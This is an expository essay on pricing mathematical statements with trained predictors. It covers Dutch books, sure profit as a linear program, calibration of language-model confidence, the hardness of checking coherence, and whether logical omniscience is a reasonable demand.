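# Betting against trained predictors of mathematical truth

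## Probabilities for mathematical statements, and what it means to bet against them

A mathematical statement is true or false, but people and programs often have to act on it before anyone has proved or refuted it. A mathematician choosing a problem wants to know how likely a conjecture is to hold, and a proof-search program does better if it tries the likelier lemmas first. A predictor is any system that gives each statement a probability. A trained predictor is one whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) come from gradient descent, the standard training procedure in machine learning. Language models such as ChatGPT are trained predictors, since they will give a probability for almost any statement when asked.

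An old way to judge a set of probabilities is to treat them as prices and ask whether someone could make money trading at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti developed it into an argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The idea needs care in mathematics because the answer to every bet already exists.

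### Uncertainty about a fixed fact

Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) describes a computation of pi to 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. The quadrillionth decimal digit, well beyond that, is either even or odd, and chance plays no part in which. Yet someone who has not computed it can sensibly give the statement "this digit is even" a probability of 0.5, because five of the ten digits are even, each of the ten appears about equally often in the digits computed so far, and nobody knows a quick way to make a better prediction.

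Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth mathematics already fixes but which a person or program has not worked out. The result of a coin toss has to be observed, whereas a digit of pi can be computed from the definition of pi. That computation may not be worth doing. In 1967, replying to a problem of the statistician Leonard Savage, Hacking discussed a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi when computing the digit would cost more than the prize.

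Logical uncertainty also depends on who is reasoning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. A laptop can compute that digit almost at once, while a person with a pencil is as uncertain about it as about the quadrillionth digit.

Probabilities for conjectures are harder to justify than probabilities for digits. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to raise their probability for the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang's theorem does not imply the conjecture, and it is hard to say how far the probability should move.

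### Shares, prices and trades

A share in a statement is a contract that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The price of the share is the predictor's probability for the statement. A trader is a person or program that buys or sells shares at these prices, and the predictor takes the other side of every trade. A buyer pays the price now and receives 1 if the statement turns out to be true, while a seller receives the price now and owes 1 in that case.

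Suppose the price is 0.70. The possible results for the trader are:

| Trade | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one share | gain 0.30 | lose 0.70 |
| Sell one share | lose 0.30 | gain 0.70 |

A buyer at price p gains 1 − p or loses p, and the seller loses or gains the same amount. If a trader's own probability for the statement is r, the trader expects to gain r − p on each share bought and p − r on each share sold, so only a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. If a conjecture is priced at 0.70, someone who thinks it 90% likely expects to make 0.20 a share by buying, and someone who thinks it 50% likely expects to make the same amount by selling.

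The bets usually use imaginary money. A tester records the predictor's prices, works out what trades a given strategy would have made, and settles them once a proof or computation decides the statements. This replaces the vague complaint that the probabilities are off with a specific profit and a strategy that earns it.

### How training produces the prices

The simplest trained predictor learns from a list of statements, such as "the 5,000th digit of pi is even", each labelled 1 for true or 0 for false using a proof or a calculation. The network takes a statement as input and outputs a probability p that it is true. A loss function measures how far p is from the label.

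Two loss functions matter here, log loss and the Brier score. For a price p, log loss is −ln p if the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. A price of 0.80 gives a log loss of 0.22 if the statement is true and 1.61 if it is false. The Brier score is the squared difference between the price and the label, averaged over all the statements. A single statement priced at 0.80 contributes a squared difference of 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. The two loss functions differ most on confident mistakes. A price of 0.01 on a true statement gives a log loss of 4.61, and the loss grows without limit as the price approaches 0, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

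The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a predictor gets its lowest expected loss by outputting the true frequency. For example, suppose a predictor is asked whether each of a set of digits of pi is even, and half of them are. If it assigns every "even" statement a probability of 0.5, its average Brier score is 0.25. If it assigns 0.9 instead, its score falls to 0.01 on the even digits but rises to 0.81 on the odd ones, for an average of 0.41. The average log loss also rises, from 0.69 to 1.20.

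Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss on a batch of labelled statements. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches. Two features matter for betting. First, statements share the same weights, so a step that corrects the price of one statement shifts the prices of others, and the loss function has no term relating the price of a statement to the price of its negation. Second, the weights stay fixed once training stops, so the same input gets the same price next year as today, regardless of what mathematicians prove in the meantime.

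### Getting a price out of a language model

Language models, by contrast, are first trained to predict text. In this stage, as *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes it, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training lowers the log loss, which here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If a false claim about prime numbers appears in print more often than its correction, a model can lower its loss by making the false claim the likelier continuation. Researchers therefore have to extract the probability that a statement is true from such a model, and they do so in more than one way.

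The first way to get a probability from a model is to read it from token likelihoods. The tester asks whether the statement is true and looks at the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token. If these are 0.48 and 0.12, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other tokens, the tester rescales the pair to sum to 1 and gets 0.48/0.60 = 0.80 for "yes". *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses a normalised probability of this kind as the price at which a trader can buy and sell.

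The second method is to have the model state a probability in its answer, as in "I am 80% sure". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. The stated number is itself generated text, so *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classes it as "a separate observable channel" from the token probabilities.

Some methods combine the two. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that starts the model's confidence statement with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so a model split evenly between 7 and 8 has a confidence of (0.75 + 0.85)/2 = 0.80. Another method in the paper samples many answers to one question, keeps the most common answer, and averages the confidence levels stated with it.

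These methods often disagree. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open language models on four sets of questions, mostly trivia and science. They held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. Their token score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The models had produced the answers in response to a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The score averaged 0.732 after that prompt and 0.149 after the bare question. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, changing the prompt changed whether the token score or the stated probability was closer to the truth. The price of a yes-or-no statement may vary less than the likelihood of a whole answer, but a language model has no single price for a statement until someone fixes the method and the wording of the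 question.

It also matters which event the probability describes. A model may give a probability that a conjecture is true, that its own answer is correct, or that it will find a proof. These are three different statements to bet on, and their probabilities can reasonably differ widely.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its prices match frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements it prices at 0.7 are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of predictions and is separate from accuracy. A predictor that prices "the digit is even" at 0.5 for every far digit of pi is calibrated, assuming that half of them are even, but its prices give no information about any particular digit. A predictor that had computed all of those digits would output only 1s and 0s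 and would also be calibrated. The two differ in Brier score, which is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the fraction of statements that were true, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. In mathematics, the tester must also choose a population of statements. Statements about the digits of pi form a natural one, but a conjecture can belong to many groups, and a predictor might be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

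Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to be able to prove or disprove, and give each a probability of success. An audit removed 13. On the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 0.617 and the observed success rate was 0.103. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that answering 0.5 to everything would have scored. The selection probably makes the result look worse than a random draw of problems would, since a model that picks the problems it rates itself most likely to solve will also pick those it most overrates. The stated probabilities are that the model will resolve each problem, so they don't show how likely it considers the conjectures themselves to be true.

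### Three kinds of profit

"Could a trader make money?" is really three questions, and a predictor may do well on one of them and badly on another.

*Sure profit* is a gain that a trader can guarantee in every case the trader considers possible. Suppose a predictor prices "the quadrillionth digit is even" at 0.5 and "the quadrillionth digit is odd" at 0.4. A trader who buys one share of each pays 0.90 and collects 1, whatever the digit is. The usual measure of sure profit divides the gain by the total stake, where a share's stake is the amount it can pay. Each share here can pay 1, so the total stake is 2 and the sure profit is 0.10/2 = 0.05. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti's theorem identifies the prices that rule one out.

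A trader makes *unbounded profit over time* against a predictor that issues new prices every day if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while the possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of a share in some unproved conjecture is 0.40 on odd days and 0.60 on even days, forever. A trader who buys a share each odd day and sells it the next day makes 0.20 each time and never has more than 0.40 at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues' standard for mathematical reasoning, the logical induction criterion, requires that no trader whose program runs fast enough can make this kind of profit.

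*Average profit* is what a trader expects to gain per share when the statements come from a fixed distribution. A trader who had sold one share in each of the 87 geometry problems at the model's stated probability would have made about 0.51 a share, despite losing on the nine that the model resolved. Any single trade could have lost money, so the trader relies on making many trades, and the profit carries over to new problems only if they resemble the old ones.

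The conjecture with the alternating price shows how these can differ. If its negation costs 0.60 on odd days and 0.40 on even days, the two prices sum to 1 every day and no single day's prices for them allow a sure profit, yet the trader's gains can grow without limit. Conversely, a predictor might misprice one even-and-odd pair on its first day and correct it on the second, which allows one sure profit but no further gains. If the mispriced pair is among a million sound ones, it will barely change the average profit of a trader who draws pairs at random. A predictor that prices "even" at 0.6 and "odd" at 0.4 for every far digit allows no sure profit on any such pair, but if half the digits are even, a trader who keeps selling "even" makes 0.10 a share on average.

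All three also depend on what the trader can work out. Calibration protects a predictor against traders who see only its prices, because buying and selling at any given price both break even on average. A price of 0.5 on each of the first 314 trillion digits of pi would be very nearly calibrated, but a trader who had the computed digits would make 0.50 on every share.

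## Dutch books over a finite set of statements

A trader who has the prices and a list of the ways the statements could turn out can find the largest profit they can guarantee with a short calculation. They don't need to know which statements are true.

### Possible cases and coherent prices

Take a decimal digit of pi that nobody has computed, and suppose a predictor prices three statements about it:

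| | A: "it is 0, 1 or 2" | B: "it is 3 or 4" | C: "it is below 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Digit from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit 3 or 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit from 5 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows are the possible cases, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The digit could be any of ten, but some digits, such as 0 and 1 or 5 and 9, give every statement the same truth value, so there are only three cases. "Possible" means only that the trader has not ruled the case out.

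Prices are coherent if some probability distribution over the cases reproduces them. If the three cases have probabilities x, y and z, then A must cost x, B must cost y, and C must cost x + y. Each case is a point whose coordinates are 0s and 1s, and the coherent prices are the weighted averages of those points, a set called their convex hull. Here the hull is a triangle with the three cases at its corners. The predictor's prices lie off it because A and B together cost 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, while C costs 0.50.

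By de Finetti's theorem, a set of prices for a finite list of statements allows no Dutch book if and only if it lies in the convex hull of the possible cases. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives an equivalent algebraic condition, that a certain system of linear equations has a solution in non-negative numbers. The unknowns are the probabilities of the cases, and there is one equation for each price, plus one that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

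One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a distribution over the cases reproduces the prices, every trade has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. The same is true of every combination of trades, so no combination can make money in every case.

The other half is the claim that incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book. In the example, the trader sells one share of A and one of B for a total of 0.60 and buys one share of C for 0.50, which leaves 0.10. If the digit is below 5, the trader owes 1 on either A or B and collects 1 on C. If it is 5 or more, nobody owes anything, so the trader keeps the 0.10 in both cases.

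### The size of the sure profit

A trader who can make 0.10 can make 100 by trading a thousand times as many shares, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test. Dividing the gain by the total stake gives a graded measure instead, and capping the total stake at 1 gives the same measure.

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the prices, and let bᵢ be the number of shares the trader buys in statement i, with a negative number for a sale. In a case w, where wᵢ is 1 or 0, the trader gains b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ). The sure profit is the best worst case available with a total stake of at most 1:

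sure profit = max over b, with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of min over cases w of Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ)

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program maximises a number t, subject to the trader's gain being at least t in every case. The cap on the stake is also linear if shares bought and shares sold are separate non-negative variables. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, solve this program to score language models and find that the models' forecasts of stock returns are incoherent.

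The trader's minimum gain is the same over single cases as it is in expectation over probability distributions on those cases, because an expected gain is an average of the gains in single cases and is lowest when all the weight is on the worst one. Each distribution corresponds to a set of coherent prices q, and the trader's expected gain under it is Σ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). So the largest sure profit is the maximum over b of the minimum of this sum over coherent q.

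The minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to trade places, since the expression is linear in b and in q and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Now q comes first and the trader replies to it. The best reply is to put the whole stake on whichever statement has the largest gap between p and q, which earns exactly that gap. The worst q for the trader is therefore the one that makes the largest gap as small as possible:

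sure profit = min over coherent q of the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|

The sure profit is the smallest amount d such that the prices can be made coherent by moving each one by at most d. It is zero only when the prices are already coherent, which proves the remaining half of de Finetti's theorem. Dragonevskiy gives the same short proof and credits the equivalence to earlier work.

For the pi digit, the trader's three shares carry a total stake of 3, so the gain is 0.10/3, or about 0.033 per unit of stake. The prices of A and B add up to 0.10 more than the price of C. Lowering A and B and raising C by about 0.033 each closes this gap, giving prices of about 0.317, 0.217 and 0.533. Moving all three by less would leave part of the gap open. The smallest sufficient price change therefore equals the trader's gain per unit of stake, which means no other set of trades can have a higher guaranteed gain per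 unit.

The measure reflects only the worst conflict. If a predictor makes the same mistake on a thousand unrelated digits, the trader's sure profit is still 0.033, because the trader has to spread one unit of stake over all of them. Capping the stake on each share instead would fix this. The same derivation then gives the smallest total price change, which grows with every extra mistake. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding statements to the list can never lower the sure profit, because the trader can ignore the new ones.

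The stake can also be defined in different ways. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, consider normalising from the gambler's point of view, the bookie's, and a neutral one. In the pi example, the most the trader could lose on the three bets taken singly is 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.90, and dividing the guaranteed loss by that gives 0.053. The most the predictor could lose on them is 1.10, which gives 0.091. Published rates of incoherence are comparable only if they use the same divisor, although the rate is zero for the same prices whichever divisor is used.

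### What incoherence costs in accuracy

Incoherent prices also do worse on the Brier score, which may matter even to someone who never intends to bet. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent prices there are coherent ones with a better score in every possible case. Any change to coherent prices makes the score worse in at least one case. De Finetti began this line of work with the squared-error score, and the 2007 proof covers every continuous proper scoring rule.

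For the Brier score, the reason is geometric, because the sum of squared errors is the squared Euclidean distance from the prices to the true case. Let q be the coherent prices nearest to p, and let w be any case. The angle at q between the line to p and the line to w is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, moving slightly from q towards w would stay inside the convex hull and come closer to p. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from p to w exceeds the squared distance from q to w by at least the squared distance from p to q.

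In the pi example, the nearest coherent prices in this sense are again 0.317, 0.217 and 0.533. The sums of squared errors are:

| | Predictor's prices | Nearest coherent prices |
|---|---|---|
| Digit from 0 to 2 | 0.7350 | 0.7317 |
| Digit 3 or 4 | 0.9350 | 0.9317 |
| Digit from 5 to 9 | 0.4350 | 0.4317 |

The improvement is certain, and it is small. Because it depends on the square of a distance, mild incoherence costs very little accuracy.

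Under log loss the nearest coherent prices are slightly different, about 0.316, 0.222 and 0.538, because each scoring rule defines distance differently. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, restate the theorem to include the size of the gain. Moving to the nearest coherent prices lowers the penalty in every case by at least the distance moved, as defined by the scoring rule. Here that distance is about 0.0075 in total log loss.

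The guarantee covers only the nearest coherent prices. Raising only C, to 0.60, also removes the Dutch book, but if the digit is 5 or more, the sum of squared errors rises from 0.435 to 0.545. The repair also doesn't identify which price was wrong. If all ten digits are equally likely, the right prices are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, so C was already correct and the repair moves it away from the truth. The three prices still improve as a group, since A and B both move towards their correct values.

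### Why checking everything is hard

Three statements about one digit give three cases. A list built from n basic statements, each either true or false, can give 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion when n is 30. The linear program needs one constraint per case.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, showed that better programming alone probably can't make checking coherence fast. They studied clauses, which are statements of the form "x, or not y, or z", each with a probability attached, and asked whether some distribution over truth assignments reproduces those probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, such a distribution exists exactly when the probabilities, treated as prices, are coherent. If every price is 1, the prices are coherent exactly when all the clauses can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem,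 the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A fast method for checking coherence would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class NP (those whose solutions are quick to verify once found). Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

If m prices are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 cases reproduces them. A short list of cases and weights is therefore enough to prove coherence, but finding that list is hard.

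Satisfiability is easy to decide when each clause has at most two parts, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that checking coherence is NP-complete even then. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring a network of points with three colours so that linked points differ. For each point, they price the statements "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue" at 1/3 each. Clauses priced at 1 require that no point have two colours and that linked points not share one. If a valid colouring exists, cycling the colours gives two more, and assigning each of the three colourings probability 1/3 reproduces all the prices. Conversely, if the prices are coherent, every case with positive probability must be a valid colouring. Checking coherence therefore decides whether three colours are enough, which is a known NP-complete problem.

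Programs can still do well on many lists. Finger describes a method called column generation, which starts with a few cases instead of writing them all out. It uses an ordinary satisfiability solver to look for another case that would bring the equations closer to a solution. If none exists and the equations still have no solution, the prices are incoherent. In the worst case, this may take exponentially long.

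### Traders limited to k statements

Dutch books are easier to check for when each one can use only a few statements. A k-limited trader can combine at most k statements in a single set of bets, and the sure profit at level k is the most that such a trader can guarantee per unit of stake. It can be computed by solving a small linear program for every group of up to k statements and taking the largest result. A list of 1,000 statements has about 166 million groups of three, each with at most eight combinations of truth values. That is a lot of work, but for any fixed k it grows only polynomially with the length of the list.

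A trader who can bet on three statements can also make any bet open to a trader limited to two, so the sure profit never falls as k increases, and at k = n it equals the full sure profit. With the pi prices, making the sure profit of 0.10 requires betting on all three statements, because the prices within each pair are consistent. A and B each imply C and cost less than C, and the prices of A and B sum to less than 1.

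Conflicts between prices can first appear at any level, where the level is the number of statements traded together. Suppose a predictor prices each of the ten statements "it is 0" through "it is 9" about an unknown digit at 0.11. Any nine of them cost 0.99 in total, which is coherent because the remaining digit could have probability 0.01. A trader who sells all ten collects 1.10 and owes exactly 1, because exactly one statement is true. The sure profit per statement is therefore zero at level nine and 0.10/10 = 0.01 at level ten.

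Dragonevskiy uses a narrower version, in which each group must also match a rule from a chosen list. For example, a statement and its negation form a group of two, and a premise, an implication and its conclusion form a group of three. This reduces the number of groups but makes the result depend on the list. Dragonevskiy also extends the Brier result to these levels. The prices that pass level k form a convex set containing every possible case, so the right-angle argument applies again. A partial repair, which moves to the nearest prices that pass, therefore improves the total score in every case, even where a full repair would take too long to compute.

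A predictor could also price every way that any two basic statements, or any three, might turn out together. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that even with such prices, for combinations of two or more statements, no polynomial-length list of linear conditions guarantees full coherence unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution). A predictor that passes the checks at level k may therefore still be open to exploitation by a trader who can combine bets on more statements.

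### What a Dutch book shows if nobody bets

The Dutch book theorem is undisputed mathematics, but people disagree about whether it gives anyone a reason to have coherent probabilities. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* identifies the extra premises needed for that conclusion. The first is that a reasoner with probability p for a statement should pay p for a share in it. The second is that a reasoner should pay for two bets together the sum of what they should pay for each. The third is that it is irrational to make choices that lose money in every case when other choices would not.

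The first of these is doubtful for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject explains that people can refuse to bet and may have good reason to. Large stakes are frightening, and small ones may not be worth the trouble. A buyer also pays now and collects later, while a seller does the opposite, so the two sides can differ in value even at the same price.

One response is to let the predictor quote two prices, a lower one at which it buys and a higher one at which it sells. These quotes prevent a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of prices fits between them, a result of Peter Walley's that Dragonevskiy restates. If the predictor lowers its buying prices and raises its selling prices by the same amount d, the smallest d that prevents a sure loss equals the trader's original sure profit, which is 0.033 for the pi digit. If the predictor's prices are uncertain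 to within 0.033, it can therefore avoid the loss by quoting buying and selling prices that reflect that uncertainty.

The premise about adding prices fails for people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. This person might consider either of two 2-dollar bets fair on its own but not the pair, because losing both would mean walking home. The Dutch book against A, B and C requires the reasoner to accept the bets together, so a reasoner who accepts single bets but not combinations avoids it.

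Neither objection has much force when the predictor is a program under test. The tester decides that every trade goes through at the stated price, and the value of imaginary money is additive. But stipulating the betting also makes the result less impressive. A sure profit for the tester shows no harm to the predictor, and reversing the trades would give the predictor a sure gain of the same size. Alan Hájek calls that a "Czech book" and asks why the possibility of a sure loss should count against incoherence if the possibility of a sure gain doesn't count for it.

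The best reply is that the problem lies in the predictor's inconsistent valuations, which the Dutch book only makes visible and which are the same whichever side gains. A share in C pays 1 if the digit is below 5 and nothing otherwise. One share of A together with one share of B pays the same in every case, yet the predictor values the share in C at 0.50 and the pair at 0.60. Its valuation therefore depends on how someone describes the payment. Brian Skyrms finds this reading in Ramsey, and in *Coherence* he traces the laws of probability to equally plain facts about value, such as that a contract paying a pound of gold no matter what is worth a pound of gold.

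The reply still assumes that two shares together are worth the sum of their separate values, which is the package premise again, and that the predictor would sell at the price at which it buys. Selling a share in a statement at 0.70 leaves a trader in the same position as buying a share in its negation at 0.30, so a tester who allows both trades has already assumed that the two probabilities should sum to 1. Brian Hedden makes this point about the argument in general. The assumption needs to be explicit for language models, because a tester can ask for a price on the negation separately and may get a different answer.

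A further difficulty is that some incoherent prices don't involve two valuations of the same thing. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof might price it at 0.90. No other price conflicts with this one, yet coherence in its classical form requires certainty of every logical truth, and on some versions of every necessary truth. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes counting a set of bets against a reasoner only if it loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. That ties incoherence to logical form, much as for ordinary inconsistency. On this reading, even in the pi example the tester would have to include the relevant arithmetic among the claims, because logical form alone doesn't make C equivalent to "A or B".

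The diagnostic reading is convincing for conflicts like the one between A, B and C, where the link is obvious and both valuations are visible, but much weaker where recognizing the link would take a difficult proof.

### Certain, coherent and wrong

A coherent predictor can be arbitrarily wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's betting prices are coherent for any list of events because they match a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one possible outcome.

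A predictor can do the same with pi. Suppose it prices "the digit is 7" at 1, every other digit at 0, and all compound statements to match, so that A, B and C each cost 0. No trader has a Dutch book against it, at any level. No other prices beat its Brier score in every case, because its score is perfect if the digit is 7. A trader who sells "the digit is 7" at 1 can't lose and might gain, but the profit isn't sure, because the trade only breaks even if the digit is 7. If the trader computes the digit first and finds a 3, each share sold makes a profit of 1, the most any share can yield, but the sure profit against the predictor is still zero.

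## Why the classical criterion asks too much in mathematics

If a predictor assigns probability 1 to the digit being 7, a trader cannot make a sure profit as long as 7 is on the list of possible cases. If the trader's calculation rules out 7, selling "the digit is 7" at a price of 1 becomes a Dutch book, with a sure profit of 1. Whether a Dutch book exists therefore depends on which cases are listed. The classical criterion lists all the logically possible cases, which in mathematics leaves almost no room for uncertainty.

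### From coherence to certainty of every theorem

A theorem follows from the axioms, so it is true in every case consistent with them. If a predictor prices a theorem at 0.90, a trader can buy a share for 0.90 and collect 1 in every such case, which is a Dutch book made of a single bet. Likewise, if the axioms refute a statement, a trader can sell shares in it at any price above 0 and never have to pay out. A predictor that allows no Dutch book must therefore price every theorem at 1 and every refutable statement at 0. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience.

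The demand applies to homework exercises as much as to famous theorems. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a student who has just learned truth tables and has to test Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula comes out true in all four rows of its table. It seems reasonable for the student to start out unsure and grow more confident with each row, but coherence requires the student to be certain before checking any of them.

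Coherence requires a price of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable statement, and no program can price all the statements of arithmetic this way. Suppose one could. Programs can refer to their own code, so someone could write a program D that looks up the price of the statement "D prints 1", then prints 0 if the price is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, and the axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove what a finished computation printed. If D prints 1, then "D prints 1" is a theorem with a price of 1, so D should have printed 0. If D prints 0, the statement is refutable and has a price of 0, so D should have printed 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the pricing program can't exist.

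The argument also sets a minimum error for any real pricing program. D does the opposite of what the program's price for "D prints 1" indicates, so the price is wrong by at least 0.5. By the classical standard, every program that can price statements of any length is therefore open to a Dutch book with a sure profit of at least 0.5. The argument doesn't apply to a finite list of statements, because someone could store the right answers in a table, but they would first have to settle every statement on the list.

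Statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have intermediate prices, but bets on them may never settle. If a share pays only when someone finds a proof, a share in a conjecture and a share in its negation might both pay nothing. A trader who buys the pair for 0.90 may lose 0.90, so prices that sum to less than 1 no longer allow a sure profit, though prices that sum to more than 1 still do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Brian Weatherson's version of the Dutch book argument, which replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, where "P or not P" isn't automatically true.

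### The pi digit before and after the calculation

The predictor in the earlier example priced A ("it is 0, 1 or 2") at 0.35, B ("it is 3 or 4") at 0.25 and C ("it is below 5") at 0.50, which let a trader who hadn't computed the digit guarantee a profit of 0.033 per unit of stake. A trader who has computed it has only one digit to consider, so the coherent prices are the truth values, and the sure profit per unit is the largest gap between a claim's price and its truth value. If the digit is 3, the trader makes 0.75 per unit by putting the whole stake on B.

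The table compares these prices with 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, which are the right prices for someone who considers all ten digits equally likely.

| What the trader has found | Sure profit at 0.35, 0.25, 0.50 | Sure profit at 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.033 | 0 |
| The digit is 0, 1 or 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| The digit is 3 or 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| The digit is 5 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 |

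In the last three rows, where the trader knows the exact digit, the sensible prices do no better than the muddled ones and usually do slightly worse.

The classical standard can even reward guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if someone knows a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, pricing it at 0.50 is certain to be incoherent, whereas a price of 0 or 1 might be exactly right. But if she guesses 0 or 1 for the parity of many remote digits, she will be right about half the time and her average Brier score will be about 0.50. Pricing them all at 0.50 would be incoherent but would give her a better score, 0.25.

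### The better-informed trader

One could object that a trader who has computed the digit merely has better information. Someone who has looked inside a sealed box can make money from people who haven't, however carefully those people set their prices, and nobody would call them incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between Dutch books, which a bookie can set up by examining only the agent's probabilities, and other sure losses, which require the bookie to have superior factual knowledge. On this view, selling A and B and buying C is a Dutch book, because it makes money whatever the digit is, but buying B after computing a 3 is not.

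The distinction is harder to apply when the trader's knowledge is a theorem. Let N be a large odd number. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime, then N divides 2^(N−1) − 1. Suppose a predictor that hasn't learned this implication prices "N is prime" at 0.30 and "N divides 2^(N−1) − 1" at 0.20. A trader sells a share in the primality statement, buys a share in the divisibility statement and keeps 0.10. The divisibility share pays whenever the primality share does, so the trader can't lose, even without knowing whether N is prime.

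Now suppose the two statements are about parcels, and the trader knows that if the first parcel contains a prize, so does the second. The same prices allow the same trades and the same guaranteed gain, but here the trader is using private information. So we can't tell from the bets alone whether the predictor has made a mistake in reasoning or just lacks a fact.

Defenders of the classical standard can reply that the predictor needs outside evidence to learn about the parcels, but could work out the connection between primality and divisibility by thought alone, because the definition of N and the axioms of arithmetic already settle it. On this view, the predictor's loss reflects a failure to use information it already had.

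That difference is real, but thinking takes time. Opening a box may take a few seconds, while computing the quadrillionth digit of pi would take months. Pettigrew argues that rationality means doing as well as one can with limited resources and from a limited perspective. If we judged choices only by how they turn out in the actual world, anyone whose choice turned out badly would be irrational. Judging them across every metaphysically possible world would still be too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so no possible world contains one without the other. But someone who hasn't learned this may reasonably treat a claim about Carmichael and the same claim about Ture as independent. Pettigrew thinks that someone who hasn't reasoned long enough to rule out a logically impossible case is in the same position.

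I find this more convincing as an account of blame than as an account of accuracy.

The trader with the theorem makes 0.10 whether or not the predictor was at fault. A tester therefore has to decide which traders the prices should be safe from, and the proposed repairs to the classical standard differ in which traders they cover.

### Changing which cases count

Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of his 1967 paper, counts only the cases that are personally possible. Roughly, these are the cases that the reasoner hasn't yet ruled out, whether by observation or by reasoning. De Finetti's theorem works for any list of cases, so coherence keeps its definition and only the list changes. Pettigrew works through an example with three statements, one of which is the disjunction of the other two. The pi-digit statements have the same structure:

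| What the reasoner has worked out | Cases left | Coherent prices | Sure profit at 0.35, 0.25, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Any | 0 |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | C costs at least as much as A and as B, and at most their sum | 0 |
| Also, A and B can't both be true | 3 | C costs the sum of A and B | 0.033 |
| The digit is 3 | 1 | 0, 1 and 1 | 0.75 |

Coherence in Hacking's sense protects a predictor from any trader who has ruled out no more cases than the predictor has. It gives no protection from a trader who has ruled out more, and it doesn't specify how many cases the predictor should rule out. It is also difficult to apply to a trained network, whose weights contain no readable list of excluded cases. A tester could ask the network whether A implies C and require its probabilities to agree with the answer, but that treats the answer as evidence of what the network has worked out.

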